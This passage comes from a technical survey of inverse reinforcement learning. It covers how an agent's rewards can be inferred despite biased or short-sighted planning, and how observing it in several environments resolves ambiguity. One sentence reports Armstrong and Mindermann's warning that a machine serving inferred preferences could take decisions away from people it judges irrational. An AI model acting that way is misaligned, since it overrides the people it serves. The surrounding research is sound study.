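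The two people who seemed to believe that a moving target had a velocity might also have been saving effort. Straub and Rothkopf acknowledge that limits on planning could produce such a result. Raising the reward for accurate tracking would help distinguish the two explanations. Someone who was saving effort should start to use the evidence fully and stop overshooting, while someone with a false belief should keep overshooting until experience corrects it. The test needs careful timing, because people who try harder may also learn faster.

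## Agents that plan imperfectly

Suppose the walker sets out for goal A, stops halfway and goes to B instead. It may want B more than its first steps suggested, or it may want A and have planned badly. Earlier sections mostly chose between such explanations by assuming a behavioural model, such as softmax choice, in which mistakes are random. But people also make systematic mistakes. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. The student probably underestimated the work and wanted to finish on time. But a student who overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later would behave the same way. An observer who doesn't know what mistakes an agent makes has to jointly infer its reward function and how it plans.

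### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward function

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that behaviour alone isn't enough to infer an imperfect planner's values, even for an observer who prefers simple explanations. They describe an agent as a planner $p$ applied to a reward function $R$, which produces the policy $\pi = p(R)$. The planner includes everything that turns the reward function into a policy, including the agent's biases and limitations. To make the task as easy as possible, they assume that the observer knows what the agent would do in every state. The observer then looks for pairs $(p, R)$ that produce this policy.

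There are always many such pairs. The table lists five for the walker with goals worth 10 and 3 and a penalty of 2 per step.

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Maximises total reward | 10 for A, 3 for B, −2 per step |
| Minimises total reward | −10 for A, −3 for B, 2 per step |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for any move the walker would make, 0 for others |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for any move the walker would make, 0 for others |
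| Makes the walker's usual moves whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything |

All five pairs predict every move correctly. The planner in the last row would produce the same moves with any other reward function, which proves the basic theorem that every reward function is compatible with every policy.

Not knowing an agent's rewards limits how well anyone can help it. Suppose a helper has to choose between two options for someone, each worth between −1 and 1 to that person. The worst possible mistake loses 2. A helper who knows nothing about the person's rewards can do no better than toss a coin, which still loses 1 on average if the options are worth −1 and 1. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever the helper does, some reward function makes the expected loss at least half the worst possible loss.

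Their definition of a planner is very broad. The planner in the last row never compares consequences, so an observer could reasonably exclude it. The reversed pair in the second row is harder to exclude, because it responds to changes in the rewards exactly as the true pair does. An engineer uses this second description when saying that a controller minimises costs. The sign is only a matter of naming if the numbers are called costs, but a helper who thought the second row's numbers were what the walker wants would keep the walker away from both goals.

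### Whether the simplest explanation is the true one

When several explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Suppose the simplest pair that fits the behaviour has a program of 1,000 bits. Adding a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward function gives a program for the policy. A second short instruction turns the policy into one of the last three pairs in the table, for example by assigning a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does. If the two instructions total 40 bits, each of these three pairs has a program of at most 1,040 bits. The reversed version of the true pair is also nearly as simple as the true pair, since it adds only two minus signs.

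This proves that the absurd pairs are close to the simplest, but not that they are simpler than the true pair. In the usual formal version of Occam's razor, each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, so an explanation even 40 bits longer starts out about a trillion times less likely. For the walker, the true pair may well be the shortest, because three numbers and an instruction to maximise the total describe its behaviour on every grid.

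The argument therefore also depends on the claim that people's true planner and reward function are much more complex than the simplest pair that fits their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a conjecture and support it with examples. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to include the strength of every such bias. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and that nobody has found a simple rule for inferring preferences from behaviour.

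The social security number example is weaker than it looks. The policy already specifies what the person would pay after seeing each number, so the strength of the bias adds no information. The right pair adds the price the person would pay without the bias. That single price may account for many biased answers, in which case the pair could be shorter than a direct description of the policy. Disagreement between cultures is better evidence if the right pair is the one people would judge reasonable, as Armstrong and Mindermann define it, but if there is a fact about how the agent plans, disagreement shows only that people are bad at finding it.

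Program length also depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the true pair has the program "0" and every other pair has a very long one. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that the instructions used in their proof be short, but they acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. Even between ordinary languages, a few bits could decide whether the true pair or its reversal has the shorter program. A built-in command to maximise would favour the true pair, while one to minimise would favour its reversal.

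Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still leaves absurd pairs among the simplest. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't help either, because each absurd pair has one trivial part. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex could still allow a hybrid that uses one absurd pair in some states and another in the rest.

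### Evidence from inside the agent

An observer who can see how an agent computes its choices may be able to tell these pairs apart. In an example by Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens. Instead of folding, she calls, which means she matches his bet and they compare hands. Alice may want to win money and believe, from the cards, that she is probably ahead. Or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to charm him, and believe from his confident play that he has the tens. The two reward functions are opposites in this situation, but both lead her to call.

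Alice's algorithm could show whether she is playing for money or wants Bob to win. If it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above one half, she is playing for money. If it estimates her chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when that chance is below one half, she wants him to win. This works only if the observer knows that a quantity inside the algorithm is an estimate of her chance of winning. A programmer may have labelled it in software, but a brain has no labels, so the observer needs further assumptions to say what its activity represents.

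Sometimes an observer can fully understand an agent's algorithm and still not know what the agent values. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, a forum post with an earlier version of the argument, describes an agent that starts by pressing button 0 and switches between buttons 0 and 1 each time someone outside presses a button called X. Perhaps the agent wants to press button 0, and X forces it to do something else. Perhaps it has always wanted to press button 1, and X frees it from some constraint. Or X may change which button it enjoys pressing. The algorithm fits all three accounts equally well. But this agent doesn't plan, whereas Alice's algorithm compares possible outcomes, which gives the observer more to interpret.

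The choice between such accounts also affects what counts as manipulation. Suppose someone buys a product after seeing an advertisement. An observer who assumes that the buyer is always rational will conclude that the buyer wanted the product, but one who thinks that the advertisement interfered with the buyer's planning can infer little from the purchase about what the buyer wants. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a machine that served a person's inferred preferences as well as possible would have a reason to take decisions away from that person if it considered them irrational.

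### Which assumptions are enough

Armstrong and Mindermann think it may still be possible to infer preferences. People often agree about what someone else wants and where that person went wrong, so they must share assumptions they didn't get from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and suggest looking for the smallest set that works.

Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, agree that an observer needs some assumptions of this kind, but argue that they can be much weaker than perfect optimality. In their framework, the observer chooses which parts of the agent's planning to specify in advance and which to infer. For example, an observer of doctors might specify what counts as a good outcome for the patient and infer how biased the doctors' beliefs are. The results then describe the doctors relative to the standard the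 observer chose.

Shah and colleagues first assume that the agent plans the same way in similar environments. This prevents the observer from inventing a new planner for every grid, but the reversed pair still fits the behaviour, because an agent can minimise the reversed rewards on every grid. To exclude that pair, they consider either assuming that the agent is close to optimal or including some tasks in which the observer already knows the agent's reward function. If the observer knows that the walker wants to reach A on one grid and sees it go there, a planner that minimises reward no longer fits.

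Both assumptions can be wrong. Someone with a strong bias may be far from optimal, and people may plan differently in tasks that look alike to an observer. The known rewards also have to come from somewhere other than the behaviour the observer is trying to explain.

### Inferring preferences, beliefs and discounting together

One approach is to specify a few ways an agent might go wrong, and to infer jointly which of them applies and what the agent prefers. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman did this in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016) for agents that walk around a grid of streets to find somewhere to eat. The agents may have false beliefs about which restaurants are open, and may discount hyperbolically, in either the naïve or the sophisticated way described in Section 4.

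In one example, Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café but turns into a doughnut shop just before she gets there. An identical doughnut shop was closer to where she started, so her route is inefficient whether she prefers the café or the doughnuts. An observer who allows only random mistakes has to assume that she makes large ones. Naïve hyperbolic discounting explains the route better. Alice set out for the café because she preferred it from a distance, and she didn't expect the doughnuts to tempt her when she got close.

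A reversal like this restricts the agent's values from both sides. The naïve walker in Section 4 sets out for A when it is six steps from A and three from B, and turns off to B when the distances are four and one. If steps cost nothing and $k$ is the walker's hyperbolic discount parameter, these two decisions imply

$$\frac{1+6k}{1+3k} \;<\; \frac{R_A}{R_B} \;<\; \frac{1+4k}{1+k}.$$

With $k = 1$, A is worth between 1.75 and 2.5 times as much as B. The lower limit is above 1 for every positive $k$, so the observer can conclude that A is worth more without knowing how steeply the walker discounts. An observer who looked only at where the walker ended up would have concluded that B is worth more.

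Evans and colleagues don't pick one explanation in advance. They describe an agent by a list $\theta$ of its utilities, its beliefs, its type of discounting, the discount parameter $k$ and its level of noise, and apply Bayes' rule to the observed actions:

$$P(\theta \mid \text{actions}) \;\propto\; P(\text{actions} \mid \theta)\,P(\theta).$$

The result is a range of possible explanations, each with a probability. Another agent, Beth, reaches the café by a long detour that avoids the doughnut shops. She may be a sophisticated agent avoiding temptation. But if a noodle shop along the way is closed, she may also have gone there first because she thought it was open, in which case she must like noodles. If she knew it was closed, her route gives no evidence of whether she likes them.

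The conclusions also depend on the prior $P(\theta)$. In a third example, an agent chooses doughnuts on two walks and the café on one. The model with hyperbolic discounting gives a probability of 0.59, only slightly better than even, that the agent prefers the café. This probability rises if the prior makes large random errors less likely. A model without hyperbolic discounting infers a preference for doughnuts. Three walks are too few to determine which inference is right.

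Evans and colleagues compared the model's explanations with the judgements of 120 people. The participants first saw an agent choose the café twice by efficient routes, then saw either Alice's or Beth's route and rated possible explanations for it. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding temptation highest for Beth. This shows that people also find the model's assumptions natural, but not that the assumptions are true, since neither Alice nor Beth had real preferences to check against.

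### Learning the planner from data

A list of biases may omit the one that affects an agent's planning, so Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner instead. They used a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. Its layers repeat a calculation similar to the Bellman recursion, but training can change the details. Once the network imitates an agent's planning, the observer can adjust its input rewards until its output matches the agent's behaviour.

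Shah and colleagues tested this on 12 kinds of simulated agent. Six had no noise: an optimal planner, naïve and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, a planner that looked only a few steps ahead, and two that over- or underestimated how reliably their moves would work. The other six were noisy versions of these. Each run used 8,000 randomly generated grids, each with rewards on seven squares. To score an inferred reward function, they planned optimally for it and measured how much of the agent's true reward the plan earned, as a percentage of the maximum.

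Assuming that every agent was optimal gave an average score of 67%, and assuming softmax choice gave 80%. Learning the planner from 7,000 grids with known rewards, and then inferring the rewards on the other 1,000, gave 90%. Without any known rewards, training the network to plan optimally and then adjusting the planner and the rewards together gave 86%. Skipping the training on optimal plans reduced this score to 3%, so the 86% depended mostly on the assumption that the agent is close to optimal.

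The results for the optimal agent show that a good fit can be weak evidence about rewards. Shah and colleagues also used each inferred planner and reward function to predict the agent's moves after the walls changed.

| Method | Correctly predicted moves | True reward earned |
|---|---|---|
| Network first trained to plan optimally | 64% | 88.5% |
| Network without that training | 72% | 2.6% |
| Exact planning algorithm in place of the network | 26% | 98.1% |

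The network without the initial training predicted the agent best, but its inferred rewards were almost useless. It had learned a planner and a reward function that together predicted the agent's moves, although each was wrong, much as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would suggest. The exact algorithm predicted few moves correctly, partly because many squares have several equally good moves, but it inferred the rewards well enough to earn nearly all the available reward.

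Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning an agent's biases is smaller than the loss from replacing an exact planner with a neural network. This holds for their agents without noise. But the exact algorithm made no allowance for noise and scored only 9% on the noisy version of the optimal agent. Averaged over all 12 kinds of agent, it scored 72%, less than either method of learning the planner. The scoring is also lenient, because a plan that goes to the best square and stays there does well even if the other inferred rewards are wrong. The experiment doesn't show how well the method would work for people, whose true rewards can't be looked up.

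### Agents that look only a few steps ahead

An agent with a short planning horizon can seem indifferent to a distant reward that it values highly. Suppose the walker can stay put, at a value of 0, and looks only three steps ahead, counting everything beyond as zero. If A is worth 10 and each step costs 2, the walker sets out for A from three steps away. From four steps away it sees only the cost of walking and stays where it is, although reaching A would give it a net value of $10 - 8 = 2$. An observer who assumed that the walker planned all the way to A would conclude that A was worth between 6 and 8.

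Raising the reward helps tell the two explanations apart. If A were worth between 6 and 8, doubling its value would make the walker set out from at least six steps away. A walker with a fixed horizon of three steps still wouldn't set out from four. If the fixed-horizon walker has to keep moving, it wanders at random until a goal comes within range, whereas a discounting walker heads for the goal from any distance.

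A short horizon can also make an agent change its mind. Suppose each step costs 0.5, the horizon is four steps, and A is five steps away and B three. The walker doesn't see A, so it heads for B. If its first step also brings it closer to A, then A comes within the horizon. A is now worth $10 - 2 = 8$ and B is worth $3 - 1 = 2$, so the walker turns towards A. A naïve hyperbolic discounter does the opposite, switching from the larger, more distant reward to the smaller, nearer one.

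Some short-sighted agents still take account of what lies beyond their horizon. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Tan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models agents that search a limited number of possible states, move towards the most promising one they have found, and then plan again. An agent judges how promising a state is by the distance to it plus a rough estimate of the remaining distance from there to its goal. It can therefore head for a goal without a complete plan to reach it.

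This lets an observer learn from failed plans. In one of Tan and colleagues' examples, an agent wants a gem behind locked doors. It uses its only key on a door that brings it closer to the gem, then gets stuck because it should have collected two other keys first. An agent that placed no value on anything beyond its horizon would have had no reason to approach the gem. Tan and colleagues report that their method inferred goals more accurately than standard Bayesian IRL across a range of such tasks, often with far less computation. The observer has to start with a list of possible goals.

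### Measuring how far people plan

Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, found that people adapt how far ahead they plan, so an observer can't assume that the depth measured in one task will apply in another. They analysed 65 people who tried to solve up to 90 puzzles on their phones. Each puzzle required a path through all the gems on a grid without visiting any point twice. Always going to the nearest gem could work in the easiest puzzles, but others required planning as many as eight gems ahead to avoid a dead end.

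Eluchans and colleagues compared people's first attempts, up to where they first turned back, with eight versions of a planner that looked between one and eight gems ahead. At each level of difficulty, the version that best matched people had the smallest depth that could solve the puzzles. Part of this match is inevitable, because anyone who solves a hard puzzle will resemble a planner deep enough to solve it. The easy puzzles are more informative, because people could have planned further ahead but behaved more like shallow planners.

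The depth limit stayed constant in Lei and colleagues' experiments in Section 5, which seems to conflict with this, but those experiments varied how uncertain the outcomes were, not how far ahead a person had to look to succeed. Either way, an observer who sees someone plan two steps ahead in an easy task can't conclude that this is the person's limit.

A harder game gives more information about the limits on an agent's planning. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* (Holton, van Opheusden and colleagues, 2025) used a version of four-in-a-row in which players take turns placing pieces on a four-by-nine board and try to get four in a line. The board has about $10^{16}$ possible positions before the game ends, so nobody can consider them all.

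Their model of a player scores each position by adding up features such as two or three pieces in a row, each with its own weight. It then explores the most promising moves first, drops moves whose score falls too far below the best, and stops with some probability after each round of search. The player may also overlook a feature, or occasionally move at random. The model has ten parameters, which are less reliable individually than three measures calculated from them:

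- planning depth, the average length of the best sequence of moves that the player finds
- the rate at which the player overlooks features
- the quality of the player's scoring, measured by how closely it matches the true value of positions

Shallow planning and overlooked features lead to different mistakes. A player who looks only one move ahead but notices everything will usually block an opponent's three in a row, because the threat is already on the board, but may still fall into a trap that takes several moves to set up. A player who overlooks features can miss the three in a row.

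Holton and colleagues fitted the model to ten people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain, eight people with damage elsewhere in the brain, and 30 healthy people of similar age. Each played 40 games. The first group played worse and overlooked more features than the other two groups. They also planned less far ahead than the people with other brain damage, but the difference from the healthy group was not statistically significant ($p = 0.073$).

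The study found no significant difference in the quality of scoring, but the $p$-values were 0.072 and 0.078, about the same as when planning depth was compared with the healthy group. With such small groups, the data don't show that scoring was unaffected. The evidence for more oversights is considerably stronger than the evidence for shallower planning.

Holton and colleagues mention steep discounting as another possible reason for shallow planning, since damage to this area sometimes makes people favour immediate rewards. A win many moves away would then matter little even to a player who could foresee it. An observer could check this by offering the same people choices between a smaller, earlier payment and a larger, later one. These choices require no search, so a person who is patient in them but plans only a few moves ahead in the game probably has trouble with the search.

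The model also assumes that players want to win, so someone deliberately losing to a child would seem to overlook many features.

### Inferring what an agent pays attention to

Oversights may follow a pattern. For example, a driver from a warm region may habitually ignore ice but notice every traffic cone. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) try to infer such habits of attention from behaviour. They assume that a driver plans with a picture of the road that contains only some of the objects on it. The driver is more likely to use a picture if it leads to good driving, contains few objects and fits the driver's habits of attention.

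In the model, including an extra object in the picture costs 1. If noticing an object improves the driver's expected reward by $G$, and the driver's bias towards that kind of object is $\lambda$, then

$$\text{log-odds of noticing it} = G - 1 + \lambda.$$

A driver with $\lambda = -10$ for ice will usually ignore a patch where slipping does little harm, but will notice one beside parked cars if slipping there would reduce expected reward by much more than 11. A driver with $\lambda = -100$ will ignore both. An observer can therefore estimate the bias by watching a driver on roads with different dangers, much as watching the walker at different detours gives the ratio of its rewards.

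Banerjee and colleagues tested this on 1,000 simulated drivers, each with randomly chosen biases between −50 and 50 for ice, traffic cones and parked cars. They generated 125 trips for each driver on 25 road layouts and estimated the three biases from the trips. The estimates for ice and cones were close to the true values, but those for parked cars were often poor.

Hitting a parked car loses 100 and ends the trip, while hitting a cone loses only 10. If noticing a car improves the expected reward by 100, the formula puts the log-odds of noticing it at 49 for a driver with a bias of −50 and 149 for a driver with a bias of 50. Both drivers almost always notice the car, so their behaviour doesn't reveal the difference in bias. An observer would need situations in which noticing a parked car hardly changes the expected reward.

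Standard IRL can infer the wrong reward for such a driver. Banerjee and colleagues simulated 100 trips by a driver who tended to ignore ice, then fitted a model that assumed full attention but allowed an extra reward for driving on ice. They also fitted the discount factor and two kinds of random error. The fitted driver behaved more erratically than the original, sometimes failed to reach the goal, and mostly avoided one of the two ice patches, although the original driver crossed both about equally often. A sufficiently flexible reward function might have fitted better, but it would still have represented the driver's oversight as a liking for ice.

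The second test was also a simulation, with 215 drivers in ten traffic scenes recorded on real roads. This time the biases concerned how other vehicles were moving, and the method recovered them reliably from 80 trips per driver, or about 12 minutes of driving. Each simulated driver kept the same picture of the road for a whole trip, whereas real drivers look around and revise what they pay attention to.

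In both tests, the observer knew the drivers' reward function apart from their biases. Without that knowledge, the observer cannot tell whether a driver who crosses ice overlooked it or doesn't mind the risk of slipping. A warning sign beside the ice would help to distinguish the two, because it makes the ice easier to notice without making it more dangerous. A driver who had overlooked the ice should start to avoid it, while one who accepts the risk should keep crossing it.

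## What behaviour in further environments adds

Putting up a warning sign and watching the driver again is an example of a general strategy of observing the same agent in more than one environment. If the agent's reward function stays the same, an observer can reject any reward function that explains what the agent does in one environment but not in another. This can remove ambiguity that no amount of data from a single environment could.

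### One reward function for two policies

As Section 3 explained, an entropy-regularised agent's policy leaves one number per state undetermined, the value $v(s)$. Suppose the observer also knows the policy $\tilde\pi$ that an agent with the same reward function follows under a different discount factor $\tilde\gamma$ or different transition probabilities $\tilde P$. The values $\tilde v$ behind this policy are unknown too, but the same rewards now have to produce both policies:

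$$\alpha\log\pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,v(s') \;=\; \alpha\log\tilde\pi(a|s) + \tilde v(s) - \tilde\gamma\sum_{s'}\tilde P(s'|s,a)\,\tilde v(s').$$

Each state-action pair gives one such equation. The walker's five-by-five grid gives 92 equations for 46 unknown values, 23 for each policy.

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the agent that is always in state X or Y chose at random between staying and moving. If $v(Y) = 0$, any number $x$ for $v(X)$ gave rewards that fitted this behaviour, including the flat rewards ($x = 0$) and the tilted ones ($x = 4$). Under another discount factor $\tilde\gamma$, the log-odds of leaving X are $(0.5 - \tilde\gamma)\,x$, and the log-odds of leaving Y are the negative of that. So if the agent leaves X 73% of the time at $\tilde\gamma = 0.25$, the log-odds are 1, which means $x$ must be 4 and the agent has the tilted rewards, up to an added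 constant.

Some pairs of policies fit no reward function. If an agent left X 73% of the time but Y only half the time at $\tilde\gamma = 0.25$, for example, the observer would know that one of their assumptions was wrong.

Changing the transitions can also let us determine $x$. If the exit from X is blocked, as in Section 3, the log-odds of picking "move" are $x/2$, so an agent that picks it 88% of the time has $x = 4$.

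Cao and colleagues give the general condition. Suppose we add a function $w$ to $v$ and a function $\tilde w$ to $\tilde v$, and the two sides of the equation still agree for every state and action. They call the pair of environments value-distinguishing if this is possible only when $w$ or $\tilde w$ is constant across states. Given one policy from each environment in such a pair, either the two policies determine the reward function up to a constant or no reward function fits both.

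They tested this on the random problem with 10 states and 5 actions from Section 3, where fitting one policy had produced the wrong rewards. Given the policies for discount factors of 0.95 and 0.25, the fit came close to the true rewards, up to a constant, from all six starting points. The errors were about a tenth as large as with one policy. They also prove that two different discount factors are enough for the agent with quadratic rewards that controls a single quantity, such as a room's temperature.

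An observer usually can't change how much an agent discounts, but a known chance that the task will end at each step has the same effect (see Section 4). For example, a 50% chance of ending turns a discount factor of 0.5 into 0.25.

The two environments also need to differ enough. If $\tilde\gamma$ were 0.49, the agent with $x = 4$ would leave X 51% of the time. An error of 0.05 in the log-odds, which is typical after 1,600 visits to X, would then shift the estimate of $x$ by 5. At $\tilde\gamma = 0.25$, the same error shifts it by only 0.2. Cao and colleagues make the general point that the equations may have a unique solution and still be too sensitive to errors in the estimated policies to be of much use.

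### When a second environment doesn't help

Having more equations than unknowns doesn't guarantee a solution, because some equations may repeat others. Take the endless grid from Section 3, where the walker has to move to a neighbouring square at every step and so alternates between black and white squares. For any discount factor, adding 5 to the reward for every move from a black square adds the same total to every route from a given starting square, because the walker leaves a black square on every other step. The observer could therefore watch walkers with a hundred different discount factors and still not know whether moves from black squares earn more. Adding walls doesn't help either, as long as every step still changes the colour. But if the walker can stay put on even one square, two discount factors are enough to determine the rewards up to a constant.

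A small change to the map may reveal very little. On the ordinary grid with two goals, a new wall between two squares changes the result of only two moves, one from each side. If the discount factor stays the same and the wall doesn't cut off part of the grid, the observer learns how much more one square was worth than the other, and 22 of the 23 missing numbers remain undetermined. A new discount factor changes the weight on the next square for every move that doesn't end the walk, and it determines all 23.

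### Choosing the environments

An observer who can design the agent's environments can learn much more about its values than one who has to wait for an informative change. Amin and Singh study this for exactly optimal agents whose rewards depend only on the state. They distinguish representational ambiguity, such as the units of reward, which no experiment can remove, from experimental ambiguity, which remains only because the observer hasn't yet seen the agent in an environment that would resolve it.

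In one maze, an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward from a square y that lies on some of the shortest paths. The agent's behaviour in a second maze shows that y is rewarding too. In a third, the agent settles at y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11 steps away. If it discounts with $\gamma = 0.8$ and stays wherever it settles, the reward at y must be at least $0.8^7 \approx 0.21$ times the reward at x.

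If the observer can set any transition probabilities, a fixed procedure finds all the rewards:

1. Put the states in pairs. In each state, let the agent either stay forever or switch to the other state in the pair. Its choice shows which of the two has the higher reward. One environment tests all the pairs at once, so each round halves the number of candidates for the best state.
2. Find the worst state in the same way.
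3. Make the best and worst states inescapable. In every other state, let the agent either stay or take a gamble that leads to the best state with some probability and otherwise to the worst. If it stays, raise the probability of the best state in the next environment, and if it gambles, lower it.

On a scale where the worst state has reward 0 and the best has 1, an agent in a state with reward 0.7 stays when the gamble offers a 50% chance of the best state and gambles when it offers 75%. Each such environment halves the range in which a state's reward could lie, for all states at once. With 16 states, finding the best and the worst takes four environments each, and six more determine every other reward to within 0.01, for a total of 14. With 1,024 states, the total is 26. In general, the number of environments grows with the logarithm of $d/\epsilon$, where $d$ is the number of states and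 $\epsilon$ is the permitted error.

The gambles use known probabilities to recover an unknown reward, the reverse of Nayebi's lotteries in Section 6, which used a known reward to recover an unknown belief. The observer doesn't need to know $\gamma$, because each choice compares one reward received forever with another. As in Section 2, the procedure can't reveal the zero point or the unit of the rewards, or rule out that the agent is indifferent.

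A single mistake by the agent can make the procedure fail. If the agent with a reward of 0.7 gambled by mistake at 50%, the search would continue below 0.5 and never reach 0.7. An observer would have to offer each choice repeatedly or fit a model of the agent's errors.

Few observers can rearrange an agent's world at will, so Amin and Singh also consider an observer with a fixed list of possible environments. They measure progress by the volume of reward functions that an experiment excludes. Each time, they pick the environment that excludes the most even if the agent responds in the least informative way. Experiments have diminishing returns because a reward function can be excluded only once, and this keeps the rule from falling far behind the best possible plan. For example, after at most about 23 environments, the volume the rule excludes falls short of what the best plan guarantees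 with five by no more than 1% of the total volume.

Amin and Singh tested how well an agent's rewards can be estimated from its behaviour in a single environment. They simulated agents on a ten-by-ten grid with one square worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. They generated 100 random mazes and applied Ng and Russell's rule for choosing among the rewards that fit the behaviour, trying several settings for each maze. Even the best estimate was off by more than 5 on at least one square.

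### Learning from surprises

Often the observer can't choose the environments. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies an observer who has to act for a person in a series of tasks. The person's reward in task $t$ is $\theta + R_t$, where $R_t$ is a known reward specific to the task, such as the reward for parking a car, and $\theta$ is an unknown reward that the person brings to every task, such as a dislike of blocking the neighbours' cars. In each task, the observer proposes a policy. If that policy falls short of the best one by more than $\epsilon$, the person is surprised and demonstrates what they would have done.

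Amin and colleagues call two reward functions behaviourally equivalent if the same policies are optimal for both in every environment and with every task reward added. This is stricter than the definition Amin and Singh used, which varied only the environment. Amin and colleagues prove that two equivalent reward functions can differ only by an additive constant, so the unit of reward is no longer ambiguous.

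The walker shows why adding a known reward fixes the unit. Goals worth 10 and 3 with a step cost of 2 give the same choices as goals worth 20 and 6 with a step cost of 4. Adding 5 to goal B changes the critical detour to $(10 - 8)/2 = 1$ step under the first description and $(20 - 11)/4 = 2.25$ under the second, so at a detour of 2 only the second predicts that the walker goes to A. The known reward also reveals whether an agent has no preferences of its own, because such an agent would follow $R_t$. This assumes that the agent values the added reward at 5. If the reward is money, the observer learns what each goal is worth to the agent in money. Two agents may still care about money to different degrees, so the observer still cannot make the comparison between agents from Section 2.

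When the observer chooses the tasks, the number of demonstrations needed doesn't depend on the number of states. The observer gives one state a reward of zero for reference, and lets the agent either stay in each other state or move to the reference state. The agent stays if $\theta(s) + R_t(s)$ is positive. Suppose $\theta(s) = 0.3$. The agent stays when $R_t(s) = 0$, leaves when $R_t(s) = -0.5$ and stays again when $R_t(s) = -0.25$, so the observer learns that $\theta(s)$ is between 0.25 and 0.5. If every $\theta(s)$ is between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations are enough to estimate them all to within 0.01.

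The harder case is when the tasks come in any order, perhaps the worst possible one. The observer keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, that contains all the values of $\theta$ still in play, and acts as if its centre were the truth. A surprise proves that the person's policy is better than the observer's, which excludes at least the half of the ellipsoid on the wrong side of the centre. The observer then draws the smallest ellipsoid around what remains. With $d$ unknown numbers, each surprise multiplies the volume by at most $e^{-1/(2(d+1))}$, and the volume can't shrink forever because values very close to the true $\theta$ always survive. The number of surprises is therefore at most

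$$2d(d+1)\log\frac{4\sqrt d}{\epsilon}.$$

With three unknown numbers and $\epsilon = 0.1$, this is about 100. Amin and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a worst-case bound better than one proportional to $d\log(1/\epsilon)$. Their proof uses a sequence of tasks that each test one unknown number, at a point where the observer has about an even chance of being right. Choosing the tasks helps so much because a well-designed task tests every state at once.

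A limit on surprises doesn't guarantee that the observer learns $\theta$. If the same task comes up every day, the observer copies the first demonstration, never surprises anyone again and learns nothing more. Amin and colleagues show that the estimate is within $\epsilon$ of the true $\theta$ once no possible task could produce another surprise, but an observer who doesn't choose the tasks can't ensure that they reach that point.

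### Agents with different, unknown discount factors

Cao and colleagues assume that the observer knows both discount factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and considers several agents that share a reward function but discount differently, such as doctors with the same aims who differ in how quickly they want a patient off a ventilator.

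If the observer guesses the discount factors wrongly, there may be no reward function that fits all the policies, in which case the observer at least knows that something is wrong. Or there may be exactly one that fits, up to a constant, and it may be incorrect. In the example with states X and Y, the agent's log-odds of leaving X were 1 at $\tilde\gamma = 0.25$, which gave $x = 4$. An observer who believed that $\tilde\gamma$ was 0.4 would calculate $x = 1/(0.5 - 0.4) = 10$. One who believed it was 0.75 would get $x = -4$ and conclude that the agent would rather be in Y. Each of these reward functions fits both policies perfectly and is the only one that does so for the assumed discount factors.

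More agents should help, because each adds an equation for every state and action but only one unknown value per state and one unknown discount factor. Yao and colleagues tested this in three small simulated tasks with three agents each. In one, agents chose between a small reward nearby and a large one far away. In another, they weighed a large reward against the risk of falling off a cliff. The third was a toy problem in which a larger reward was less certain. They tried all combinations of discount factors in steps of 0.01, and in every task only the true combination had a reward function that fitted. With just two agents in the toy problem, however, each pair of discount factors they tried had exactly one reward function that fitted. About 40% of these reward functions led to large errors in new tasks.

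Their rewards depended only on the state, which makes a false fit harder to find. If every action has a separate reward, extra agents may not help. In the example with X and Y, each further agent adds one informative number, its log-odds of leaving X, and one unknown, its discount factor, so the observer always has more unknowns than informative numbers.

The usual fitting methods can also go wrong when the discount factors have to be estimated. Yao and colleagues show that a direct extension of Ng and Russell's rule may give two agents the same discount factor even though they behave differently, and that the most likely parameters may not reproduce the agents' policies. They propose two corrected methods, one for exactly optimal agents and one for entropy-regularised ones. The learned rewards mostly worked well in new tasks, but the entropy-regularised method made sizeable errors in the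 toy problem. The method for optimal agents estimated the discount factors there at about 0, 0.35 and 1, which were in the right order but were not the true values. Yao and colleagues suggest that the order is enough to show which agent cares more about the short term. That may be so in their tasks, but the observer who guessed 0.75 instead of 0.25 would have got even the order wrong.

### What has to stay the same

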